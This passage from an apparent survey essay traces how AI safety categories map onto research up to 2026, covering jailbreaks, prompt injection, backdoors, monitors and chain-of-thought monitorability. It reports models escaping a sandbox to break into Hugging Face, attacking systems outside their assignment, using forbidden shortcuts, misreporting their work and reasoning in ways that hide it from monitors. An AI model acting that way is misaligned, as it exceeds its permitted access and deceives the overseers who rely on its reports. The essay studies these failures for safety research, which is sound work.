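Ecoffet and colleagues also doubt that such gaps are always faults. They study open-ended search, in which researchers set up conditions for a variety of solutions to emerge instead of optimising one objective. Evolution worked this way. Its only "objective" was survival and reproduction, and people have departed from it by using birth control, making art and caring about justice. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what is valuable in human life comes from this departure. This does not make a robot that tosses mugs more acceptable, but it shows that the 2018 scheme assumes a designer whose wishes are the standard for everything the system does.

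Learned reward models raise the most practical difficulty, because they have become a standard part of training language models. Leike and colleagues had hoped for something like them, writing that if a model could learn to predict $R^*$, "the specification problem would disappear". But they warned that an agent could still exploit small errors in the predictor where it had received too little feedback.

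Suppose that people have rated thousands of short answers, and that a reward model predicts their ratings well. During training, the language model begins to write answers of 2,000 words, unlike anything people rated. The reward model gives these 0.9, and people would give them 0.3. This is a specification problem for the language model, because its reward differs from what the designer wants. It is also a robustness problem for the reward model, because its objective of matching people's ratings was fine but it failed on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who sees bad specification will collect ratings of long answers, while one who sees poor robustness will try to make the reward model less certain about anything unusual. Both would probably help, but a count of papers by category would count them separately.

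Safe exploration is a less obvious case. Leike and colleagues wanted the island robot to avoid the water throughout training, but its reward includes no separate penalty for each time it gets wet along the way. A2C and Rainbow ignored the warning signal that gave their distance from the water because they had no means of using it. One could fairly say that the reward left out something the designer wanted. The paper nevertheless defines the reward function and $R^*$ as identical in this environment and classifies the problem as one of robustness. Even the formal test therefore depends on how much of what the designer wants the researcher writes into $R^*$.

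The distinction is still useful for a given system with a given reward, because asking whether a perfect optimiser would do harm is a good way to find out what to repair. It is harder to apply when a system contains several learned parts, each with its own objective, because the answer then depends on which part the question is about.

### What CSET kept

The scheme has been most successful as a way of explaining AI safety to people who don't work on it. In 2021 CSET organised a series of briefs for policymakers around its three headings. The December brief on specification uses the scheme's terms ideal, design and revealed, and thanks Maini for his comments.

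Rudner and Toner applied the terms to real systems. Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants' résumés and trained it on the company's past hires. The ideal specification was to give strong candidates high ratings, but the design specification gave high ratings to candidates who resembled earlier hires. After several months, engineers discovered that the revealed specification included marking down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Their other main example is social media recommendation systems. A platform wants engaged users and presumably doesn't want extremists, but it builds a system that maximises engagement, and some users find extremist material very engaging.

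Rudner and Toner thought it important that these cases are harder to spot than the gridworld failures. Engineers usually notice a simulated robot exploiting a bug long before anyone uses it, but the misspecifications that should worry officials show up only slowly or at a large scale. Rudner and Toner advised asking of any proposed system which objective its designers have given it and what perverse behaviour pursuing that objective could encourage.

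The brief also applies the idea to people. If managers want staff to understand a subject and require them to attend an annual training session, staff will sit through the session and mostly ignore it. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem* applies the 2018 vocabulary to law in the same sense. It treats a legal rule as a specification that may fail to capture the rule's purpose, and examines terms such as "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds". A rule that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation uses that amount as a stand-in for danger, much as the mug robot's designer used position as a stand-in for safe delivery.

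Assurance changed more. CSET's overview defined it as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. Rudner and Toner (2021) devoted the corresponding brief to interpretability, which they called a means to assurance. They contrasted neural networks with a simple formula that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, where anyone can see how much each factor counts. For image classifiers, they described saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. One map suggests that a model recognises a sailboat partly by the sea around it. But these maps don't show an operator what would have changed the result, and Rudner and Toner found existing interpretability methods unsatisfactory overall.

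This account mostly drops enforcement, even though a person can understand a system perfectly and still have no way to stop it. The omission spread to work that drew on the briefs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) takes its three categories from CSET, describes assurance as analogous to interpretability, and then calls the three insufficient for people and AI systems flying aircraft together. Some of what this version leaves out, such as a pilot's ability to take back control, was part of assurance in 2018.

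CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) drew on DeepMind's description of the field but searched the scientific literature for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning is one way of working on specification, and interpretability is one way of working on assurance. These narrower terms suit a literature search better because scientists use them to describe their own papers. Toner and Acharya said their three areas were not a complete breakdown of AI safety.

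### Specifications that anyone can read

Since Leike's team and Ortega and Maini used the term, "specification" has also come to mean a document that describes, in ordinary language, how a company's AI models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both cover, for example, whose instructions take precedence and which requests a model should refuse.

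Such a document fits awkwardly into the 2018 scheme because it falls between the ideal specification and the design specification. It can differ from the ideal because its writers may forget things or choose the wrong words. It isn't quite the design specification because training adjusts a model's weights to a numerical signal, and a person or program has to turn the text into that signal, for example by rating answers against it. This extra step allows two new kinds of error, since the text may misstate what the company wants and the ratings may misapply the text. The model may also still learn something else from the ratings. But outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the document, which they couldn't do with a secret reward model.

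*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a scale for ranking specifications of this kind, from level 0, with no safety specification, to level 7, where the specification captures everything people might want in every situation. Level 2 is a specification in natural language that a black-box AI system interprets. A constitution that a language model applies when it grades answers would seem to belong at level 2.

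The same paper separates a safety specification from a reward function, and the absent-supervisor gridworld helps to explain why. The agent in that world should behave the same with and without the supervisor, which is a comparison between two runs. A reward function assigns points within a single run, so it typically can't express such a requirement. Leike and colleagues worked around this with an $R^*$ that applies the 30-point penalty whether or not the supervisor is present. This produces the right behaviour in that world but doesn't state the requirement.

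*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* belongs to a tradition of mathematical guarantees and notes that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers. *The Missing Layer* (2026) uses the word "specification" even more broadly. It sets out a grid whose rows are layers of oversight, including specification, and whose columns are concerns such as alignment, robustness and security. In the specification row, the alignment cell contains the rules of Constitutional AI, the method in which Anthropic's models judge answers against written principles. The robustness cell contains "safe operating envelopes", the limits within which a system may work. Robustness therefore needs its own specification in this grid, whereas the 2018 scheme treated the two as parallel categories.

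The word "spec" in OpenAI's title gives little reason to think that OpenAI and Anthropic took the idea from DeepMind's scheme, since programmers had called written requirements "specs" long before 2017. The 2018 category still describes these documents well, even if it didn't lead to them, because they address how to tell a system what its makers want, a problem Ortega and Maini put under specification.

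### Assurance for outsiders

Assurance also had an older meaning in engineering, and recent usage has mostly returned to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) attributes its sequence of specification and validation, then design, then verification to a "classic safety engineering framework". In this sequence, assurance is the confidence that verification provides. The 2026 edition, from Singapore AISI, adds that verification should also give assurance that a system "is what its developers claim it to be". This shifts some of the checking from the system to the company that made it, as in an audit.

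A safety case is the most developed form of this older idea. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in hazardous industries prepare such arguments for regulators, and *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer first specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable, then divides the claim that none of them will happen into smaller claims about parts of the system, and supports each one. The paper sorts the supporting arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the outcome in any realistic setting, so a test of its skills would be suitable evidence. The other three categories cover systems that could cause it. Control arguments rely on safeguards around the system, trustworthiness arguments on its good behaviour, and deference arguments on the judgement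 of other AI systems that have earned trust.

For the mug robot, an inability argument might be that the arm cannot move fast enough to throw anything. The speed limit, which the 2018 scheme classed as enforcement, is now used as evidence. Logs and interpretability tools can also be evidence, and Rudner and Toner expected interpretability to make audits easier. The 2018 category therefore supplies material for safety cases. But Ortega and Maini were concerned with what operators need to watch and restrain a running system, while a safety case must persuade somebody, often an outsider, before the system runs. Both the method and the word came from industrial safety.

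An audit against a published specification also can't show that the specification itself is wrong. In the 2018 terms, the auditor compares the revealed specification with the published document, so the audit can only find fault with the model. In the Singapore sequence, checking the document itself is part of validation. Ortega and Maini had no separate name for this check. In their scheme, it concerns the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification, and the auditor has no written version of the ideal to compare with.

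## What do robustness and monitoring research cover today?

Robustness is a heading in both the 2018 and 2021 schemes, while monitoring was half of assurance in 2018 and became its own heading in 2021. Developers still use both words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released that September, has one chapter on robustness and another on "monitorability". But the work these words describe has changed a good deal, and the card covers some of the old monitoring topics in its chapter on alignment.

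### From altered pictures to hostile prompts

For years, research on deliberate attacks concentrated on image classifiers. Researchers had found that they could alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. In a common formulation, the attacker has an image $x$ with the true label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ such that

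$$f(x+\delta;\theta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\theta$ its weights, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ the largest change to any of the numbers that make up the picture. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the attacker may change every number by up to 1% of the range from darkest to brightest.

One explanation for this weakness is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a picture's 150,000 numbers by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. A picture that scored 10 now scores −5, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". Neural networks are more complicated, but small changes to their inputs can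 add up in a similar way.

A leading defence, adversarial training, includes the attack in the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta)\big).$$

In adversarial training, an inner step finds the worst permitted change to each training example, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. This prepares the model for the changes its designer allowed, but gives much less assurance about others.

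In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned researchers against focusing too much on this one formulation. Defences were struggling to keep up with attacks, and many real attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Malware, for example, can evade a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program. They recommended research on changes that people can see, attacks that nobody has specified in advance, and attackers who can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. These conditions describe attacks on chatbots fairly well.

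A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model handles, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what its user asked for. Injections are more dangerous when the model is an agent, because it can send money or private data if it follows the injected instruction. The size limit $\varepsilon$ has no obvious counterpart for these attacks, since an attacker can write anything. There is also no single correct label, so a person or another model has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

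The defence still resembles the one for pictures. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find inputs that make its models fail, and trains the models to withstand them. In the company's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a separate evaluation with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

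The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a defence fails on 0.21% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 3% after 15 attempts and 88% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures give only a rough idea of how risk accumulates, but they show why a defence that works 99.79% of the time may not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it resists every one.

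Some of the comparisons favour the newer model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, and it acknowledged that those models were therefore bound to do worse. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In the card for the later GPT-6.2 models, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance and said that it had adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests.

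### Unfamiliar situations

The other part of robustness in 2021 was handling distributional shift and rare or extreme events. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden and ignore one on a shirt or the side of a bus. They noted that self-driving cars still failed in rare road situations even after training on petabytes of driving data. They also cited the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices, set off a feedback loop and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value.

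In 2016, methods for handling distributional shift included weighting training examples by how common they would be in use. By 2021 the emphasis had moved to tests and data. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred benchmarks with "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to those with "mild" ones. They also recommended finding or simulating highly unusual examples, because the performance of many systems depended largely on the amount of data and the size of the model.

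The 2021 scheme also split in two a problem that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016. It placed good performance on unfamiliar inputs under robustness, and placed recognising failure under monitoring, as anomaly detection and calibration. An engineer who improves a speech recogniser on noisy recordings may need both.

OpenAI now also uses the term "distribution shift" to qualify test results. In the Astra card, the company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by having both redo past coding tasks from its own staff. It warned that the results were an imperfect guide to customers' use because of "distribution shifts between internal and external deployments". This extends the 2016 concern about models to the tests used to evaluate them.

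### The right skills and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a skilled system pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, moved another part of distributional shift into alignment research. Let $R$ be the reward that the designer intended and $R'$ the reward for some other goal. The problem can arise whenever

$$R(s) = R'(s)\ \text{in every training situation } s, \qquad R(s) \neq R'(s)\ \text{in some situations in use.}$$

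An agent that pursues $R'$ earns the same reward in training as one that pursues $R$, so more training in the same situations does not favor the intended goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar case in 2021, a "competent error" in which a digital assistant knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Suppose a company trains such an assistant in an office where everyone flies to Frankfurt. The assistant may learn to book the city in the request, or it may learn to book Frankfurt. The company then moves it to an office where only 30% of trips go to Frankfurt. The figures below are invented.

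| | Bookings completed | Bookings to the right city |
|---|---|---|
| Old office | 98% | 98% |
| New office, assistant cannot use the new booking system | 30% | 30% |
| New office, assistant learned "book Frankfurt" | 98% | 30% |

Both assistants in the new office get the traveller the right ticket 30% of the time, so a benchmark that records only this rate scores them equally. But the one that fails at the booking system leaves the traveller with an error message, while the other spends the company's money on unwanted flights. A more capable model would be less likely to fail at the booking system, but it might book the wrong flights more efficiently.

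The 2021 scheme placed this idea under two headings. Hendrycks and colleagues put competent errors under robustness. In the chapter on alignment, they wrote that a system may break its objective into smaller goals that come to steer its actions in place of the original one. They cited the same earlier paper in both places. DeepMind's work the following year, with the agent that followed the wrong partner, focused on the goal the system had learned. This made the problem a question for alignment, because the designer needs to know that goal as well as how accurate the system is.

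The alignment chapter of OpenAI's card reports tests of whether Astra's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training, several of them built after training had finished. In one, models attempted extremely hard security tasks with a forbidden shortcut available. Astra's training had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not included this shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, while Astra did so in none.

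The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra's restraint depended on the wording of its instructions. It gave the model simulated security tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the results are hard to apply to real use. Like distributional shift research, this work tests a trained system in conditions it has not met, but it checks which limits the model respects. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on successive versions of a model from the o3 training run, using cases where graders, users and developers want different things, although their wishes usually coincide in training.

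### Alarms and confidence

Monitoring in the 2021 scheme begins with anomaly detection. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual. They asked for detectors that catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, because operators who get too many alarms start to ignore them.

Figures in OpenAI's card show how difficult that is. When Astra redid 54,218 coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 cases of severe misbehaviour, which OpenAI defined as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Suppose all 34 flags were correct. A detector that caught 99% of such cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks would raise about 575 alarms, about 540 of them false.

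Developers deal with this by using several layers of monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI first runs classifiers that need little compute on a model's internal activity and accepts some false alarms. Other models then check the flagged cases for behaviour such as deception and unauthorised actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a trial on recorded activity from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In the trial, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran the trial itself on an incident it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch new kinds of incident, which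 was the purpose of anomaly detection. The work has grown a great deal, but much of it now looks for known kinds of misconduct.

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For every confidence level $q$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = q) = q.$$

If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. This comparison works well for a classifier that gives one label with a probability, but it is harder to apply to several paragraphs of text, which may contain a dozen claims of varying certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested teaching models to attach calibrated confidences to such answers.

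The Astra card addresses the same concern in two other ways. It reports how often answers contain factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, and its monitor counts concealed uncertainty as a type of misbehaviour. Neither measure tests calibration, which is whether the model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Simpler error counts seem to have partly displaced calibration tests, though one company's report is limited evidence about a whole research topic.

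### Honesty and planted flaws

Honesty was part of monitoring in 2021 because a supervisor relies on what the model says. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that language models produced fluent explanations that were entirely made up. Work on honesty has since grown and moved under alignment. The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's alignment chapter includes a test of whether a model misrepresents its work in the final report on a coding job. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

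OpenAI gave two reasons for its concern. A model that misreports its work is harder for people to supervise, which is the argument made in 2021. Such deception may also be a sign that the model generally puts finishing a task ahead of safety, which is a concern about its goals. The same test therefore serves both purposes, and OpenAI had to choose which chapter to put it in.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and can later trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a face-recognition lock that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They recommended that researchers plant known flaws of this kind to test whether their detectors could find them. Researchers now follow this advice well beyond backdoors. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Apart from false alarms, only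 artificial cases that the company uses to check the monitor have ever triggered that level. Højmark and colleagues likewise tested their measure of reward-seeking on a model that another group had trained to cheat.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

For the last component of monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 that large research groups start scanning models for hazardous abilities, because large language models had acquired abilities that their makers had not planned, such as arithmetic in GPT-3. They had in mind a constantly updated set of tests for skills such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods on any topic.

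Testing models for dangerous abilities has become a field of its own, with government institutes and specialised non-profits. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks on four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. The institute tests autonomy separately, with simplified versions of AI research and of a system copying itself to other computers. Unlike results in anomaly detection and calibration, the results of these tests can determine which safeguards a company must apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and when Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company.

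The tests quickly stop being useful. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI's card, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. For this reason, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it observed was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Tests of ability have the same problem, since a model that suspects it is being tested may not show everything it can do. Cheating is a separate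 problem that makes a model's score hard to interpret, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability had no heading of its own in 2021, though Hendrycks and colleagues touched on it when they suggested predicting a model's abilities from its weights alone. It is now a separate field that provides tools for monitoring, and companies as well as academic groups work on it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will send interpretability researchers to analyse the internals of models, mainly to monitor training runs, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

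Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested what can be established with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict properties from a model's internal activity. An open model, DeepSeek-14B, examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws and wrote out its reasoning. The probes detected whether that reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes might have been detecting what the model had just read.

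The researchers then suppressed the activity pattern that the probe used to identify a flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is some evidence that the pattern affects the answer, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

Li and colleagues then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the reasoning. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened. Two human graders agreed with each other far more often than the jury agreed with either of them.

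A second study had the opposite result. The models answered factual questions, some with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell when the hint had changed an answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well, and seven kinds of internal analysis failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change. Li and colleagues concluded that showing a link between a model's reasoning and its computation doesn't show that the reasoning can be monitored, or vice versa. Their samples were small and their models far less capable than Astra, so the experiments show that one can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

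### Reading the model's reasoning

The reasoning in these experiments is a chain of thought, the text that many recent models write before they answer. The 2021 scheme had no category for reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., July 2025), whose many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, called it a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. The paper also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

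There were already doubts about how well a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. In an Anthropic study from April 2025, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

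In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. That reasoning is easier to trust as evidence about a model if the model cannot easily shape it to suit a reader.

Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought. The company measures monitorability by the share of misbehaving runs that each of three monitors catches. One monitor sees the reasoning, one sees the actions, and one sees both. Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra had significantly more control over its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that monitoring with full information also became less effective at most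 output lengths. The AI Security Institute's evaluations suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without writing down any reasoning had grown about tenfold.

OpenAI noted that its findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall than its predecessor. A model's actions alone are often enough to expose a highly destructive act. They are less useful when a model does badly on purpose, because its failure looks like an honest mistake. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases, where the reasoning is the main clue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the results underlined the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

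More text can also mislead a monitor. Exame reported a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more with the reasoning. The institute noted that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only the company's own models to process the full reasoning. Other studies found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions did not, so the result is a warning only about this pairing of monitor and model.

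The cause of the decline is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which runs information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several of them were less worried about Astra than about the precedent for other companies. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist and his colleagues, gave a fuller answer in November. Some changes in architecture, and better text prediction after pre-training, improve what a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what it writes. These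 are separate abilities, so the point about architecture is compatible with OpenAI's statement about Astra.

Pachocki and his colleagues called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expected models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding monitors in the tests. It also described a commercial obstacle. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes little, and can sometimes match its performance, but needs more computation.

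### Which names still fit

Adversarial robustness research still uses methods developed for image classifiers: searching for the worst input, training on it and then testing with an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI now applies them to prompts. Work on distributional shift is now split between robustness, monitoring and alignment. Little of the original monitoring category is still called monitoring. Hazardous capabilities became a separate field, honesty moved towards alignment, and developers now use the term mostly for supervising agents as they run.

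In 2021, monitoring researchers took the model as given and tried to build better detectors. OpenAI now measures how easily the model can be monitored. Its November study traces this to pre-training, architecture and reinforcement learning, which teams that build detectors don't control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for chain-of-thought monitorability. Such a standard would have to apply to the people who design and train the models.

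## How well did the categories match the research that was done?

A classification can match the research in three ways. Finished papers may fit under its headings. Researchers may use the headings themselves, for instance to name their teams. Or the headings may have changed what somebody chose to study or fund. Only the last would show that the classification influenced research, since a paper can fit under a heading that the researchers never saw.

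### Sorting the papers afterwards

In 2022, Toner and Acharya made a large count for CSET of research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods that let a system learn what its objective should be). They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters by which papers cite each other. They drew search terms from three overviews of AI safety and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then used random samples to estimate the share of relevant papers in each, and dropped every cluster below 40%.

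Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained. The three on robustness held 6,154 papers, the two on interpretability 5,004, and the three on reward learning 4,039. One robustness cluster alone had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, such as pictures altered to fool a classifier. The search terms may partly explain the dominance of adversarial examples. DeepMind's description of robustness mentioned distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration, but Toner and Acharya searched for only the last two. They left out "distributional shift", one of the five problems of 2016, because people use the phrase throughout machine learning. They called their brief an exploratory look and warned that the clusters contain some irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones.

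Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorted a much smaller sample by hand in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They wanted to know what the leading companies study so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To develop their 11 categories, they consulted experts and seven existing agendas and taxonomies, including the 2016 and 2021 papers and the CSET brief. They read each paper's title and abstract, chose the best-fitting category, and used a language model to check their choices.

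Two categories, one of them multi-agent safety, had no papers. Delaney and colleagues didn't sort the rest under the older schemes, but most of their categories fit there fairly naturally.

| Category | Papers | Nearest heading, 2016 | Nearest heading, 2018 | Nearest heading, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Scalable oversight | Specification | Alignment |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | None | Assurance | Monitoring |
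| Robustness | 10 | Distributional shift | Robustness | Robustness |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | None | Assurance | Monitoring |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | None | Specification | Alignment |
| Honest AI | 3 | None | Assurance | Monitoring |
| Safety by design | 2 | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | None | Unclear | Unclear |

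About half of the papers fit the 2016 list. Interpretability papers don't, because Amodei and colleagues set transparency aside. The 2018 and 2021 schemes each cover 75 of the 80 papers and divide them identically, with 34 under specification or alignment, 31 under assurance or monitoring, and 10 under robustness. Delaney and colleagues left systemic safety, the only 2021 area without a 2018 counterpart, out of their scope. So for research that companies do on their own models, the two schemes differ mainly in their category names.

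A fit of 75 out of 80 overstates how well the categories matched the research. Headings as broad as "assurance" can cover almost any test or tool, and some work fits more than one heading. Work on honesty, for example, could as easily go under alignment, where OpenAI now reports it. Delaney and colleagues had also based their categories partly on the older schemes, so some agreement was inevitable.

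### How much error is there in a count of 80?

Each paper in this sample is worth 1.25 percentage points, so a few mistakes can change a category's share by several points. IAPS's earlier summary under the same title counted 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues then found that a fault in their code had excluded relevant work. The corrected version of September 2024 has 80 papers, so nearly a quarter of the final sample had been missing. A month later, Arthur Conmy checked the data on mechanistic interpretability, the subject he knew best, and commented under a LessWrong post that linked to the survey (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *IAPS*). He said that the survey had missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on the subject from the period and mislabelled another paper. If ten such papers were missing, interpretability's share would be 32% instead of 24%.

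Companies also don't publish everything, and Delaney and colleagues pointed out that how much they withhold varies by subject. Interpretability work is fairly harmless to publish, but a paper on attacks against a company's defences could help attackers. The 13% for robustness may understate how much robustness work the companies did.

### Letting a language model sort

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort far more papers, mainly to find out how safety research treats harm to Black communities. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named those communities. To do this, Silva first had to map safety research as a whole, starting from 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

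A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that treated safety only as a side note and gave each of the others a main topic from a list of 19. Silva adapted the list from research directions that Anthropic recommends and from the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The list includes only one of the five problems from 2016, scalable oversight.

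To check the labels, Silva had a model from another family, Gemma, repeat the work on samples. Raw agreement between two sorters can mislead, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper was committed enough to its subject to stay in the study, and also 85% of the time on which group of topics it belonged to. But kappa was 0.46 for the decision to keep a paper and 0.83 for the choice of group. Working backwards, chance would have produced agreement of about 72% in one case and 12% in the other. The division of papers among topics therefore deserves more confidence than the total number of safety papers.

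This test does not show that the labels are right, since two models can make the same mistake. One author reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases, but this review missed any papers that both models had mislabeled in the same way.

### What changed between 2020 and 2025

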